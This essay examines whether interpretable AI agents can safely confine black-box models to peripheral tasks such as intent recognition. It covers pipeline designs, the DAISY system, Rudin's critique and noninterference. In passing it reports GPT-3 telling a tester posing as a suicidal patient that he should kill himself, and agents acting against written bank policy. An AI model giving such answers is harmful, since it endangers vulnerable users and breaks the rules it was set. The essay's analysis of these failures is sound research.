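# Using black-box models only for peripheral tasks in an interpretable AI agent

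## How an AI agent gets from a request to a decision

An AI agent is a computer program that acts on a request, for example by looking up a delivery, booking a seat or blocking a bank card. An agent is interpretable if a person can read and check each step that leads to its output. This is hard to achieve when people address the agent in ordinary language, because the programs that handle ordinary language best are large neural networks, and nobody can follow in detail how such a network gets from input to output. Some designers therefore confine the network to peripheral tasks, mainly working out what the user wants, and leave the choice of action to steps that a person can read. Whether this division makes sense depends on the agent's parts and what passes between them.

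### The pipeline model

*Conversational Agents* (2022), a survey by the AI researchers Mattias Wahde and Marco Virgolin, describes a pipeline model that divides an agent's work into three stages. Input processing converts the user's words into a statement of what the user wants, in a predefined format. Decision-making uses that statement to look up any facts it needs and produce a result. Output processing turns the result into a sentence for the user. A voice agent also needs speech recognition before the first stage and speech synthesis after the last.

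The first stage usually produces a statement with two parts, an intent and its slots. The intent is what the system thinks the user is requesting, such as booking a flight, and it comes from a list or has a fixed form. A slot is a detail the request needs, such as the departure city or the date. The intent recogniser is the component that turns the user's words into an intent and slots. The simplest systems ask their questions in a rigid order, but a slot-based system gives the user some freedom by keeping a form with blanks. It can fill two blanks at once from "I want to book a flight to Paris on the 3rd of December" and then ask only about those that remain.

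The middle stage, the decision core, uses the intent, the slots and stored records to select an action. *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration* (2023), another survey, calls deciding what to say next "dialogue management" and splits it between a tracker that summarises the conversation so far and a policy that picks the next move. Other writers use "dialogue manager" for all three stages, not just the middle one.

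The stored records sit in a knowledge base. *DAISY* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2022) describes agent software of the same name that keeps the knowledge base separate from the procedures that use it, so someone can replace one restaurant's menu and opening hours with another's without changing the procedures. The separation also makes faults easier to find. If a reply contains a wrong date, either a record or a procedure is wrong, and a person can inspect each separately.

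Take a small assistant for bank-card customers, with three intents and one fixed rule for each:

- "Card has not arrived": send the customer the delivery status.
- "Card is lost": block the card.
- "Close my account": close the account.

Its only slot is the card the request concerns, and its knowledge base holds the customers' cards, deliveries and accounts. The three intents are simplified versions of real ones. *A Pointer Network-based Approach for Joint Extraction and Detection* (2024) lists `card_arrival`, `lost_or_stolen_card` and `terminate_account` among the labels of BANKING, a data set for intent recognisers. A working bank needs far more intents, but three are enough to show how the parts work together.

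### Opaque and interpretable parts

A black-box model, or opaque model, is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow. A neural network is opaque even when every part of it is available to inspect. *The five Is* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion numerical parameters and produces each output through the joint action of a vast number of artificial neurons. Secrecy can have a similar effect, but it is a different problem. For example, a bank might refuse to show anyone the three rules it runs on a server, but a person who obtained them could read them in a minute.

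The black box in today's agents is usually a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text to read and write language. Publishing a network's parameters does little to make it easier to understand. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten LLMs, seven with openly available parameters and three, all Gemini models, that Google offers only as a service. Nobody can trace a decision through the seven open models any better than through Gemini. Disclosure removes opacity that comes from secrecy, so the argument about where to put black boxes in an agent concerns opacity that comes from complexity.

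People can explain a black box's output after the fact by applying a separate method, often a second model that approximates the first, but the explanation may not match what the black box did. An interpretable component needs no second method, because its steps are the explanation. Wahde and Virgolin, like the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin before them, insist on this distinction. When a DAISY agent explains how it found the largest city in France, it lists the operations it has just executed: retrieve all cities, keep the French ones, sort them by population from largest to smallest, and read the name of the first.

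An example in *The five Is* shows, apparently by accident, how such a record can help people find mistakes. The paper gives a procedure for finding the second largest city in France, which collects the French cities, sorts them in ascending order of population and takes the second element. This returns the second smallest city instead. A reader with no knowledge of programming can spot the mistake in the steps and fix it by changing one word. The agent's sample explanation repeats the ascending sort in plain English, so even a user who never saw the procedure could catch it. In a neural network, the same mistake would show up only as wrong answers. The mistake was still published, though, so readable steps help only if someone reads them.

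### One message through the three stages

Suppose a customer of the bank writes: "I ordered a new debit card two weeks ago and it still isn't here."

| Stage | Receives | Passes on | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input processing | The customer's sentence | Intent: card has not arrived. Slot: debit card | Whether the intent fits the sentence, but not how a neural recogniser arrived at it |
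| Decision-making | The intent, the slot and the customer's records | Action: send the delivery status. Status: posted on 3 March | Which rule applied, which record it used and what the record contained |
| Output processing | The action and the status | "We posted your debit card on 3 March." | The sentence template and the date that went into it |

From the intent onwards, a clerk with the rule list and the customer's file could redo everything by hand and get the same reply. The first stage is different, and it helps to see exactly where the difference lies. For their experiments Wahde and Virgolin put a neural network called the Universal Sentence Encoder in front of DAISY to match users' wordings to the requests it had learned. The encoder converts a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. The program then compares the vector *u* of the user's sentence with the vector *v* of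 each stored request by their cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which approaches 1 as the two vectors come to point the same way. The stored request with the highest value wins. In the bank's case the customer's sentence might score 0.8 against "my card has not arrived" and 0.6 against "I have lost my card" (invented figures), and the first intent would go to the core. A person can read those scores and redo the comparison. What nobody can read is why the encoder gave the sentence that vector and not one a little closer to "lost".

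People therefore learn more from checking the core than from checking the recogniser. Anyone who reads the rule for lost cards knows that the assistant will block the card whenever a message is given that intent, whereas confirming one of the recogniser's labels only establishes that this one label is correct. But the rule doesn't prevent errors caused by a wrong label. If the recogniser labels a delivery question "card is lost", the core will follow its rule correctly and block a card that is merely late in the post.

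A recogniser can be a hand-written grammar instead of a neural network. *Conversational Agents* describes semantic grammars, which are hand-written lists of interchangeable phrases. In a grammar for a car-rental agent, "is there" and "do you have" both count as the start of a query, while "for less than", "under" and "below" all introduce a price limit. With a few such lists, the agent can assign the same pattern to a question about a car for less than 100 dollars per day and to one about a car below 300 a week. A person can read the whole grammar and say in advance which sentences it will accept. However, it may not accept sentences its writer never thought of, and Wahde and Virgolin concede that one can rarely, if ever, write down every way to phrase a request. Neural recognisers cope with far more variety, but they also make mistakes. On Banking77, a test with 77 banking intents, El Assadi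 and colleagues measured 85.0% accuracy for the best of their LLMs and 91.6% for the best of the models that, like the encoder above, turn text into vectors.

Output processing can be simple. *ADL* (2025) presents a language for defining chatbots and includes a conditional reply about blocking a bank card. If the slot for reported fraud is true, the reply mentions the report and announces a block. Otherwise, if the slot for a temporary block is true, it announces a temporary block. If neither is true, the reply is just "We will block your card." A bank employee could quickly check all three cases against the bank's policy.

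### One model for all three stages

In 2023 the pipeline was still the normal commercial design. *Enhancing Pipeline-Based Conversational Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that most platforms for building task-oriented agents, including Google Dialogflow and IBM Watson, used it with hand-written rules in the middle. The paper rates such agents as more reliable but less human-like than the alternatives. Much newer work drops the stages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as an LLM plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the model's prompt, runs external tools and feeds the results back, repeating these steps until the task is complete.

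In this design, the harness sends the LLM the customer's message about the debit card, along with the conversation so far, the bank's instructions and a description of each available tool. The LLM writes a tool call, such as a query for the card's delivery status. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the prompt, and the LLM writes the reply. One model reads the request, chooses the action and words the answer, and the system never has to produce an intent or fill a slot.

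*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses a single prompt with tool calls to avoid a complex modular pipeline. *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) names two further drawbacks of modular systems: each module needs its own training, and an error in one carries over into the next. The second drawback applies to the bank-card assistant, where a misidentified intent leads directly to a wrong action.

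The single-LLM agent's harness can log every tool call, so the bank can check afterwards whether and when the agent blocked a card. But the step from the conversation to the tool call takes place inside the LLM. The model may write out some reasoning first, which a person can read, though the design doesn't guarantee that the call follows from this reasoning in the way that the block follows from the rule for lost cards.

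Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, tested agents of this kind at an imaginary bank. One LLM agent talks to a simulated customer, searches 698 documents on the bank's products and policies, and calls tools that change accounts. In one task a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the policies for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it. For a customer who wants to close a credit card, the bank's protocol prescribes four checks in a set order: open disputes, a replacement card on its way, the age of the account and the outstanding balance. (Real policies, it is worth noticing, run to much more than one fixed rule per intent. A readable core for this bank would need all of these conditions written into it.)

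A person can read every one of those documents, but not how the single-LLM agent turns them into a decision. The two designs are easy to confuse because both work from written rules. In the pipeline the rule is the mechanism that selects the action, whereas in the single-LLM agent it is text in the prompt, and a black box determines how it affects the action. When Shi and colleagues gave their agents exactly the documents that each task required, which ruled out search failures, the best model they tested, Claude 4.5 Opus, still completed only 39.69% of the tasks on a single try. The tasks are long, averaging between nine and ten tool calls, and models released since may well do better. The study also compared LLM agents only with one another, so the figure is not evidence that a pipeline would have completed more. It does show that an agent can act differently from its written policy, and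 the single-LLM design has no intermediate step where a reader could see this happen.

A black box is much more tempting at some stages of an agent than at others. The first stage has to handle whatever people type, whereas the core of the bank-card assistant receives one of three intents, and someone can write a rule for each in an afternoon. Wahde and Virgolin would accept a black box for identifying the intent but not for making the decision. Their position needs an argument because the core acts on whatever label the first stage gives it. The argument has to establish which stage can be opaque, if one must be, and what follows for the others.

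## The proposal to use black boxes for reading requests but not for deciding

Wahde and Virgolin published their rule in 2021, in a short position paper that they offer as a kind of manifesto. It sets a different condition for each stage of the pipeline:

- **Input processing** may use any method, including a black box, provided that the method ends by mapping the user's words to one of a set of explicit "intention sentences", where the decision core starts its work. If the match is imperfect, the agent should tell the user that it may need a clarification.
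- **Decision-making** must consist of interpretable primitives. These are operations such as fetching, sorting and comparing, whose purpose and working a person can easily understand.
- **Output processing** starts from readable sentences. A black box may reword them but may not change their meaning.

Wahde and Virgolin say they are "adamant" that black boxes do not belong in the parts of an agent "directly concerned with decision-making". The word "directly" allows for a black box that identifies the intent of a request, though this clearly has some effect on the decision. They acknowledge this effect and ask for research to identify and minimise the risk. The rule applies only to the finished agent. Developers may use opaque methods to build it, for example to help it learn new procedures, as long as a person can read the resulting procedures.

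### Finding the second largest city in France

A knowledge base of four cities is enough to trace how the core answers the paper's question about France, with the mistaken ascending sort changed to a descending one.

| Operation | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FindAll | Collect the items whose country is France and whose category is city | Lyon, Marseille, Paris, Toulouse |
| SortDescending | Order them by population, largest first | Paris, Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse |
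| GetElement | Take item 2 | The record for Marseille |
| ExtractValue | Read the name in the record | "Marseille" |

France and cities are parameters, so the same sequence of operations with other parameters could tell a bus passenger which stop comes second after this one. In that case an ascending sort, nearest stop first, would be right. A person can also teach the agent a sequence like this in conversation, one plain-language instruction at a time. The paper's sample lesson repeats the mistaken ascending sort, and the imaginary agent replies "Understood". Teaching by conversation gives the teacher full control over what the agent learns, so the agent also learns the teacher's mistakes.

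### The argument for the rule

The case for the rule rests on four claims:

1. Opaque models that make decisions sometimes fail badly, and nobody can foresee when.
2. Explanations produced after the fact do not solve this.
3. Developers can build the decisions a task needs from readable steps, at an acceptable cost.
4. An explicit list of intents limits what an opaque recogniser can do.

Black boxes can fail in unforeseeable ways, and explanations of their behavior are unreliable. These are two reasons to keep them out of the agent's core. Readable steps can take their place there, and the list of intents makes a black box tolerable at the input. Wahde and Virgolin never present the argument this way, and they leave the point about the list mostly implicit, but the proposal depends on all four points.

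### Failures nobody can foresee

The most alarming example in the 2021 paper is a test of GPT-3 as an assistant for people with mental health problems. A tester posing as a patient asked whether he should kill himself, and the model answered that he should. GPT-3 could answer many other questions sensibly, and nobody could have predicted this answer by inspecting its parameters. If the agent's core were readable, a clinician could check every sentence it can produce before any patient uses it. In their later paper on DAISY, Wahde and Virgolin go further and write that interpretability can make it possible to guarantee that such an agent never gives a harmful answer.

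That claim is too strong. The clinician can check the sentences, but whether a sentence does harm also depends on the question it answers. If a recogniser mistakes a question about doubling a dose for one about going for a walk, the agent could reply with the approved sentence "Yes, that is safe", which would be dangerous advice.

A more general objection is that a customer might reasonably prefer an assistant that makes one inexplicable mistake in ten thousand requests to one that makes an easily explained mistake in every hundred. GPT-3 dates from 2020, later models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, and readable programs fail too, as the French cities show. The best reply is that people can look for a readable program's mistakes before anyone uses it, and that a corrected step stays corrected. This reply is strong when the program is short and a single error is serious, as with closing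 a bank account, but weaker when each error does little harm and the total number matters more. So the claim about unforeseeable failures seems true of black boxes in general, but it doesn't justify the rule for every agent.

### Why explanations after the fact are not enough

Wahde and Virgolin rely here on an argument from Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be a readable model that does the same job, and nobody would need the black box. So if people still need the black box, any explanation of it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which.

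An explanation can also match a model's outputs without matching how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS, unlike ProPublica's model, is probably not linear, and that age and criminal history are both correlated with race. ProPublica's model could therefore have shown an effect of race even if COMPAS never used it.

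Rudin partly agrees with the objection that an imperfect explanation can still expose a fault. She would keep many of these methods under the more modest name "summaries of predictions". She also thinks that even an after-the-fact explanation would have revealed the problem with a neural network that judged x-rays partly by the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Such explanations are therefore useful to a developer looking for patterns, but much less useful to a customer who wants to know why the bank blocked her card.

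Another answer is to work out what the network's parts do instead of approximating it. This avoids Rudin's objection, because the result would describe the network itself, but it has been extremely expensive. One AI safety researcher roughly estimated that training an image classifier cost about $50, while the ten or so person-years that people had spent trying to understand one cost about $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much. The researcher expected later efforts to be cheaper. Still, at anything close to that ratio, a bank that needs to recognize only three intents would do better to write a rule for each.

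### DAISY and the cost of readable steps

DAISY is Wahde and Virgolin's attempt to show that readable steps are practical. A DAISY agent stores patterns that recognise a request, sequences of operations that work out the answer, and sentence patterns that express it. One lesson creates one of each. The agent then looks for ways to generalise. After a lesson on finding a cheap hotel, for example, it asks the teacher whether it may treat other price levels in the same way.

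Wahde and Virgolin tested DAISY on two public collections of dialogues. KVR contains requests to an in-car assistant about directions, weather and appointments. They took requests about hotels, restaurants and places of interest from the other collection, MWOZ. They taught DAISY one request in each of these six categories and relied on the Universal Sentence Encoder to handle other wordings. They compared DAISY with two neural systems from 2020, DF-Net and GPT-3. DF-Net's developers had trained it on the same collections. Each GPT-3 prompt contained two worked examples, with at most three knowledge-base entries per example.

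The scores depend on whether an answer contains the right facts, such as the time of a meeting or the address of a museum:

precision = correct facts given / all facts given

recall = correct facts given / all facts the answer should have contained

An agent that answers rarely but accurately has high precision and low recall. Wahde and Virgolin used the original collections and a simplified version they made of each. The simplified versions had 15 test requests per category, made by combining three wordings with five sets of details.

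| Test set | DAISY: precision / recall | GPT-3: precision / recall | DF-Net: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified KVR | 100.0% / 81.5% | 85.3% / 73.3% | 51.6% / 60.7% |
| Simplified MWOZ | 100.0% / 75.0% | 97.2% / 85.8% | 37.3% / 41.7% |
| Original KVR | 92.3% / 32.1% | Not tested | 68.3% / 57.6% |
| Original MWOZ | 86.5% / 20.5% | Not tested | 29.6% / 42.2% |

The paper's abstract summarises this as higher precision but lower recall. The full results are more mixed. On the two simplified sets, DAISY had better recall than DF-Net, and it beat GPT-3 on one but not the other. A note in the paper explains that the system could not produce a false positive on those sets, so its perfect precision there is not much of an achievement.

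DAISY's recall fell sharply on the original collections, and on MWOZ it may have been even lower than the table shows. The paper gives 20.5% for both recall and F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Both figures cannot be right, because a precision of 86.5% and a recall of 20.5% would make F1 about 33%. The recall figures for the individual categories also match the F1 figures, so this looks like a copying error. If 20.5% is the true F1, recall was about 12%.

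DAISY had one lesson per category, so it unsurprisingly missed most of what people asked. Some expected answers also contained facts that DAISY had never learned to include. For example, one appointment answer in KVR gives the date, the time and the fact that the user's sister will attend, but DAISY's lesson covered only the event and its time. Wahde and Virgolin could have given DAISY more lessons, but they worried that this would look like an unfair advantage. The comparison is uneven in other ways. On the original collections, DAISY faced only the first turn of each dialogue, and GPT-3 had far less information to sort through than DF-Net.

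The experiment is better evidence of how little work it takes to start building such an agent than of how much it would take to finish one. The six lessons needed only 15 kinds of operation, and Wahde and Virgolin had defined them all by the end of the third lesson. They expect the number to grow very slowly as agents take on new tasks. That may be right for looking things up, which is all the test involved, but a bank's policy on closing accounts has exceptions and checks that a hotel search doesn't. They also didn't study whether users understand or benefit from the explanations. It is plausible that readable steps take an acceptable amount of work for small, stable tasks, but the DAISY experiment doesn't show whether this holds for larger ones. How an agent restricted this way compares with current LLMs is a separate question.

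### What a list of intents can contain

The bank-card assistant can only take one of its three fixed actions, whatever happens inside a neural recogniser. It can't promise a refund or invent a fee, and the bank can review all three outcomes before the first customer writes in. The list of intents limits the assistant much more tightly than a list of tools limits a single-LLM agent, which can combine its tools in any order and write anything to the customer.

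However, the list only limits the possible outcomes. The recogniser still picks one, and it can pick the wrong one, as an example from DAISY shows. A user in the MWOZ data wrote, "I would like to go to an Indian restaurant in the North." The encoder matched this to a request DAISY had learned, for information on a restaurant with a given name. It then matched the word "restaurant" to a name in the knowledge base, Restaurant Alimentum. The core looked up that record correctly and told the user about a moderately priced restaurant serving modern European food. When Wahde and Virgolin required exact matches for details such as names, DAISY replied that it didn't understand.

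They concede that approximate matching brings back the risk of nonsensical answers that they had criticised in neural systems. The version with approximate matching also didn't follow their own rule that an imperfect match should lead to a request for clarification. They suggest having the agent ask for confirmation whenever the similarity score is too low. They add that the core can always explain what it did, so the user would at least learn that the agent had looked up Restaurant Alimentum.

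Both remedies, explaining an action afterwards and asking the user to confirm it, are fine for restaurants. For a bank, an explanation is little help once the assistant has closed the wrong account, and a confirmation question helps only if the recogniser's score is usually low when its label is wrong. The list of intents limits what the black box can make the assistant do, but the rule does not measure how much harm a wrong label can still cause. This is also why people dispute whether an intent recogniser is really peripheral.

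### The case for making the recogniser readable too

Rudin's position leads to a stricter rule. She argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and she rejects the common belief that these models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of arrests.

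One of her examples is CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules. It looks for the rule list *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules in *f*),

where *λ* is the price of each rule. At *λ* = 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find a list of three rules. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

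The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears. Rudin says COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and that it would be interpretable if the owner published it. Her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. Different algorithms varied in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more from being able to read the results, which let them correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions.

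Rudin considers two possible regulations. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She doesn't discuss intent recognisers, but her reasoning extends to them easily. The recogniser's label determines which of the bank's rules runs, so the reasons for wanting a readable core also apply to the recogniser. If the recogniser were readable too, the bank would have no black box to contain.

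Readable recognisers do exist. A linear text classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) writes the general form as

*f*(*z*) = *λ*ᵀ*φ*(*z*) + *λ*₀,

where *φ*(*z*) is a list of numbers recording which words the text *z* contains, *λ* holds the learned weights (it has nothing to do with the *λ* in CORELS), and *λ*₀ is a constant. The classifier assigns the label if the total is above zero.

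Suppose that for the intent "card is lost" the word "lost" has a weight of +2.0, "arrive" has −1.2, every other word has 0 and the constant is −0.5 (invented figures). A customer writes, "I've lost track of when my new card should arrive." The total is 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the assistant blocks the card. This is a bad mistake, but anyone can see that the word "lost" caused it, and a developer can correct it more precisely than anyone could correct a neural recogniser. Giving the word pair "lost track" a weight of −2.0 would bring the total down to −1.7, and the developer could say exactly which other messages the change will affect.

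It is harder to say how accurate such classifiers are. *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking* (2019) used a linear model to classify sentences from public comments on proposed regulations, citing such models' simplicity, quick training and strong performance on text classification. Its model used 30,000 words and word pairs. Nobody would read through all of their weights, although only the weights for the few terms in a given sentence affect its label. The study also added averaged word vectors to each sentence, and a person can't interpret the numbers in those vectors one by one. So even a study that favoured simple models gave up some readability, presumably to gain accuracy.

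### Tasks where neural networks have the advantage

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tasks with a small number of meaningful variables, and critics point out that her conclusion may not hold for images or sound. She accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision but maintains that designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

The gap is clearer in speech recognition. In one experiment, researchers trained neural networks using a method that encouraged them to behave like small decision trees, which a person can read. The neural network scored about 0.95 at recognising stop consonants, such as "p" and "t", in recorded speech, while the decision tree scored about 0.75. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores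 1. Recognising stop consonants is far easier than transcribing a whole sentence.

A ban on black boxes at the input would rule out good voice agents, at least for now. A designer could instead use an opaque speech recogniser followed by a readable intent classifier. A clerk could check the transcript against the recording, and every later step would be open to inspection.

The case is less clear for typed requests. Words are meaningful features, which supports Rudin's argument, but people can express the same request with almost no words in common. The customer who wrote that she had ordered a debit card two weeks ago and "it still isn't here" used neither "arrive" nor "delivery". A linear classifier would label her message correctly only if it had learned from its training examples that "ordered" or "isn't here" indicates a late card.

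Rudin's weaker regulation would be most useful here. Under it, a bank would have to publish the accuracy of a readable recogniser alongside that of its neural one. If the neural one were only one percentage point more accurate, the bank would have trouble defending its use for requests that can close accounts, but if the gap were twenty points, insisting on readability would harm more customers than it protected. Wahde and Virgolin's permission to use a black box for intents makes sense in the second case, but they don't require anyone to check which case applies.

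### Cognitive Emulation

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, applies a related idea to AI systems much more powerful than a bank assistant. It uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone understanding how. It argues that developers usually gain new capabilities by adding Magic, and proposes instead to compose simpler systems, use as little Magic as possible, and record where each piece is and why it is there. It compares this to the programming language Rust, which prevents memory errors by default and requires programmers to mark any section of code that needs a riskier operation as "unsafe".

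Wahde and Virgolin's rule forbids black boxes in the core, however small, whereas Conjecture's proposal would accept some Magic anywhere as long as developers minimise and track it. Conjecture also wanted the system to reason as people do, and to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It hoped such a system would have roughly human abilities and fail in familiar, human ways, so that existing laws and institutions could cope with it. One test is whether these systems could replace the people in an organisation without drastically changing how the organisation behaves. Conjecture expected this to be a slower route to advanced AI but thought the extra safety was worth the delay.

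Critics questioned whether the company could compete with developers who didn't restrict themselves this way, and several asked for a concrete research plan. Conjecture had deliberately left out most technical details, saying that other companies were racing to build ever more powerful AI. Outsiders therefore had no design to evaluate. The proposal also has an internal tension, because a faithful emulation of human thought might need a lot of what Conjecture calls Magic. People can't explain much of their own thinking. A strong chess player, for example, often sees a good move before being able to say why it is good. Conjecture acknowledges that a lot of human intuition counts as Magic by its definition.

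The most important criticism for ordinary agents is that having many components doesn't by itself make a system interpretable, so someone has to show that the particular design is. A bank could build its assistant from three LLMs, one to identify the intent, one to choose the action and one to write the reply, with readable messages passing between them. Nobody would be able to say why the second LLM had decided to block a card, even though the assistant's diagram would look just like Wahde and Virgolin's pipeline.

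## What makes a component's role peripheral

An assistant that consists of three LLMs can have the same diagram as Wahde and Virgolin's pipeline, so a component doesn't become peripheral just by having its own box. Some other test has to separate the tasks a black box may do from the tasks it may not. There are three plausible candidates:

- By position, a component is peripheral if it runs before the decision core starts or after it finishes.
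- By function, a component is peripheral if it translates something from one form into another and doesn't choose between actions.
- By influence, a component is peripheral if changing its output would not change the action.

Wahde and Virgolin use all three tests without distinguishing them. They use position when they put input processing before the core of their pipeline, and function when they let a black box reword a reply only if the meaning stays the same. They use the third test, influence on decisions, when they concede that an intent recogniser "may have an influence on the decision-making" and therefore fails that test.

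The tests can also give different answers in systems that advise people. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) define an LLM's role as the position or function that designers give it when it helps a person decide. They sorted 113 papers on such systems into 17 recurring patterns and tried them on clinical diagnostic cases. The choice of pattern could influence both the LLM's output and the decision. A designer who knows a component's position and function therefore still has to find out how much influence it has.

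### Influence as noninterference

Computer security has an exact version of the influence test. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982, in *Security Policies and Security Models*, under the name noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To check this, take any history of commands *w*, delete the commands that came from the first group, and run the rest. The system passes if, for every history,

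output(*w*) = output(purge(*w*)),

where "output" is what the second group sees and "purge" is the deletion. On a military computer, for example, a public terminal should show the same thing whether or not officers have been editing secret files. The definition works just as well for protecting a result from a source that people don't trust, and this is how it applies to agents.

Let *r* be the output of some component, *s* everything else the core reads, and core(*r*, *s*) the action the core selects. The component does not interfere with the action if

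core(*r*, *s*) = core(*r*′, *s*) for every *r*, *r*′ and *s*.

The recogniser in the bank-card assistant fails the definition of peripheral. If its label changes from "card has not arrived" to "card is lost" while the customer's records stay the same, the assistant blocks the card instead of sending a status message. A more accurate recogniser would fail too, because the definition concerns what would happen if the label were different, regardless of how often the label is wrong.

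Any intent recogniser that is useful to the core fails noninterference, because it is useful only if different labels can lead the agent to act differently. If a recogniser passed, the core would select the same action whatever the label, and the bank could replace the recogniser with a program that always outputs "card is lost" without any customer noticing. The only useful recognisers that pass are those whose labels never reach the core, such as one that the bank uses to count how many people write about late cards each month.

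Security researchers ran into the same problem. A login screen that rejects a wrong password interferes in the strict sense, because its response depends on a secret, but it would be useless otherwise. The usual remedy is to permit influence only through a named channel. The pipeline has this weaker property because its list of intents confines the recogniser's influence to a channel that people can read and log. If two recognisers work in completely different ways but give a message the same intent and slots, the core will select the same action. A single-LLM agent lacks this property because its model makes the tool call directly, without an intermediate label.

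Noninterference can also hold for some labels and not others. If the bank split "card is lost" into "lost" and "stolen" and blocked the card in both cases, confusing the two labels would not change the bank's action. To limit its recogniser's influence, a bank could first find which pairs of labels lead to different actions, then measure how often the recogniser confuses those pairs.

### Seven components under the three tests

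| Component | Runs outside the core? | Only translates? | Leaves the action unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intent recognition | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Slot extraction | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Document retrieval | Depends on the design | No, it selects what the core reads | No |
| Risk scoring | Yes | No, it evaluates | No, if the score can cross a threshold |
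| Shortlisting options | Yes | No, it eliminates options | No |
| Rewording replies | Yes | Yes, if the meaning stays the same | Yes, for the action already taken |

Speech recognition is a very clear case of translation, but it can still change the action. If a customer says "I haven't lost my card" and the transcript reads "I have lost my card", the assistant will block the card. Slot extraction is usually translation too, but not always. If a customer with two cards asks the bank to block "the one I use abroad", the extractor has to infer which card she means, and that inference determines which card the assistant blocks.

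Document retrieval is harder to classify. By position, it is outside the core if the search runs once before the core starts, but not if the core calls for a search halfway through its work. In both cases, the search can change the agent's action. In Shi and colleagues' lost-wallet task, for example, an agent whose search missed the policy on cancelling cards would have had no reason to refuse the freeze the customer asked for.

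Suppose the bank gives every report of a lost card a fraud score from 0 to 100 and sends any report above 80 to an investigator. Raising a score from 79 to 81 triggers an investigation, though raising it from 20 to 40 has no effect. The score passes the position test because it comes before the core and arrives as a plain number. But it is a judgement about the customer, not a translation of what she wrote. If a neural network made that judgement, the readable rule "investigate above 80" reveals very little about why she is under investigation.

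Shortlisting is the hardest case for the position test. If a program cuts twenty job applicants to five, a recruiter can study those five carefully and follow a rule anyone can read, but the program has already rejected the other fifteen. A designer could move any amount of the decision-making into a step like this, before the core, and still describe the core as interpretable.

Only rewording replies passes all three tests, and only if "the action" means the one the core has just taken. In a longer conversation, the customer's next message depends on how she understood the last reply, so a change of wording can change a later action. And if an agent's whole job is to answer questions, as with medical advice, its replies are its actions, so rewording can change the current action too.

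Classifying components by position therefore counts too many as peripheral, while classifying them by influence counts almost none. Classifying them by function gives more sensible results, but it depends on what counts as translating, and people disagree about whether intent recognition does.

### Whether recognising intent is already deciding

The argument that intent recognition is part of decision-making has two premises. The first is that, with the records and rules fixed, the recogniser's label alone selects the agent's action. The second is that whatever selects the action makes the decision. If both are true, the recogniser makes the decision, and anyone who wants to keep black-box models out of decisions has to keep them out of intent recognition too.

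The first premise is clearly true of the bank-card assistant, but the second would make every input a decision-maker. Suppose the bank checks for open disputes before it closes an account. If the label and the rules are fixed, the records determine the action, because the account closes only if they show no dispute. If the label and the records are fixed, the rules determine it, and if the whole assistant is fixed, the customer's message does. By the same standard, a thermometer decides when the heating comes on. Determining the action when everything else stays the same therefore can't be what makes the recogniser a decision-maker.

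A defender of the rule can also say that the recogniser describes what the customer reported, such as a lost card, and doesn't decide what to do about it. The bank's policy doesn't affect whether the recogniser's label is correct. The rules are the policy, and nothing the customer wrote could make it correct to block lost cards. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. An intent label is like the detective's record, which is mistaken if it doesn't match the basket. A rule is like the shopping list, because if the basket doesn't match the list, the mistake is in what the man bought.

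A court interpreter is a good test of this reply. An interpreter who turns "I was not there" into "I was there" could send an innocent person to prison, and with the rest of the evidence fixed, that one sentence might settle the verdict. The decision to convict would still belong to the judge or jury, who relied on a false report. So a component can have enormous influence without making the decision. Courts still treat interpreting as risky, so they want qualified interpreters and let the parties challenge a translation.

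But the comparison makes the recogniser's role look more peripheral than it is. An interpreter passes on a whole answer, with its hesitations and qualifications, whereas a recogniser reduces a message to one entry on a list. An interpreter who listened to a witness for ten minutes and could then say only "she admits it" or "she denies it" would be much closer to giving the verdict, because the interpreter would have done most of the weighing before the judge heard anything.

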